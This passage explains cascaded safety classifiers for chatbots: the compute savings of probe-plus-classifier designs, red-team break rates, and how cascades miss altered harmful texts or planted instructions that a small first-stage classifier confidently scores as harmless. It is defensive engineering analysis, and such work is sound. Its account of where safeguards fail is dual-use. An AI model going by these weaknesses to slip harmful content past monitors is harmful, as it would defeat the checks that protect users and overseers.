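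In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the request and the answer together. Red-teamers, whom Anthropic pays to attack its systems, then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt. But the new classifier took 50% more compute to run than the pair, so the researchers turned to cascades.

### How a cascade saves computation

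*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method by Viola and Jones for detecting objects in pictures, where a cheap test rejected most of the picture before slower tests examined the rest. The average cost of a cascade with two stages is

cost = cost of stage 1 + share escalated × cost of stage 2

In Anthropic's first cascade, the smaller classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.1, or 0.43, times as much compute as running the larger classifier on every exchange. A very small classifier would save more. If GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds for a short text and sent 5% of traffic to a guard that took 426 milliseconds, the average would be about 47 milliseconds.

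Anthropic's final system uses a probe on the chatbot's internal states as its first stage. The probe runs while the chatbot writes its answer and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This makes the second stage a small parallel ensemble. The probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, and the combination beat either member at the same refusal rate. That fits the argument about differences between members, because the probe works with the recipient's own tokenizer, window and ability to decode text.

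| System | Computing cost, relative to the old pair | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

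The saving in computation is large and well documented. The refusal rate of 0.05% is also very low, but the system screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A filter for spam, insults or crime in general would have to classify far more borderline messages.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on it and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness and no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. At the earlier cascade's rate, they would have been expected to find 1.7 serious weaknesses in that many attempts, so finding only one could easily be luck. It is safer to conclude that the system became much cheaper to run without becoming noticeably easier to break. Experts outside the main red-teaming programme found methods that worked on all the questions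 against the earlier cascade, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

### What the first stage doesn't escalate

In a cascade, the larger model receives only the texts that the first stage escalates. If the first stage fails to escalate 10% of altered harmful texts, the whole system misses at least 10%. If the second stage also misses 5% of what it receives, the total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5%. A cascade is therefore a poor defense against tokenizer and length attacks when its first stage is a small classifier with a short window and a tokenizer that breaks up altered words.

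Escalating a text only when the first stage is uncertain makes the problem worse, because a classifier can confidently misclassify a text. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Prompt Guard 2 gave planted instructions a median score of 0.002. A cascade that escalated only scores between 0.3 and 0.7 would have passed most of them without sending them to the second stage.

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied how to choose which texts to send to a larger model, using two versions of Llama Guard 3 with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. On one benchmark, a perfect rule would have sent only 5% of texts to the larger model and raised F1 from 0.67 to 0.81. The small model's uncertainty poorly predicted which texts needed the larger model, with an average F1 of 0.35. A separate program trained to recognize those texts reached 0.50. That program uses the small model's internal states,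 so it may also miss a disguise that the small model can't process.

A lower threshold for escalation helps more. When Li and colleagues set the threshold using the scores of harmless texts, the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 64% of the planted instructions and 5% of the harmless texts. That false alarm rate would be intolerable if every flag blocked a message, but it is reasonable if a flag only sends the message to a larger model.

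The operator can also send a message to the larger model if it is longer than the window, if normalization changed it, or if it has unusually few characters per token, even when the small classifier scores it as harmless. Checking for these features takes little computation. Harmless messages that have them require some extra computation, but the system doesn't block them unless the larger model flags them.

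Checking a random sample of the messages that the first stage passed would reveal some of its misses, but slowly. If 1 message in 1,000 is harmful and the first stage misses 10% of those, only about 1 in 10,000 passed messages is harmful, so a sample of 1,000 would usually contain none. Sampling more heavily among messages with odd characters, unusual length or unreadable strings should find altered texts sooner.
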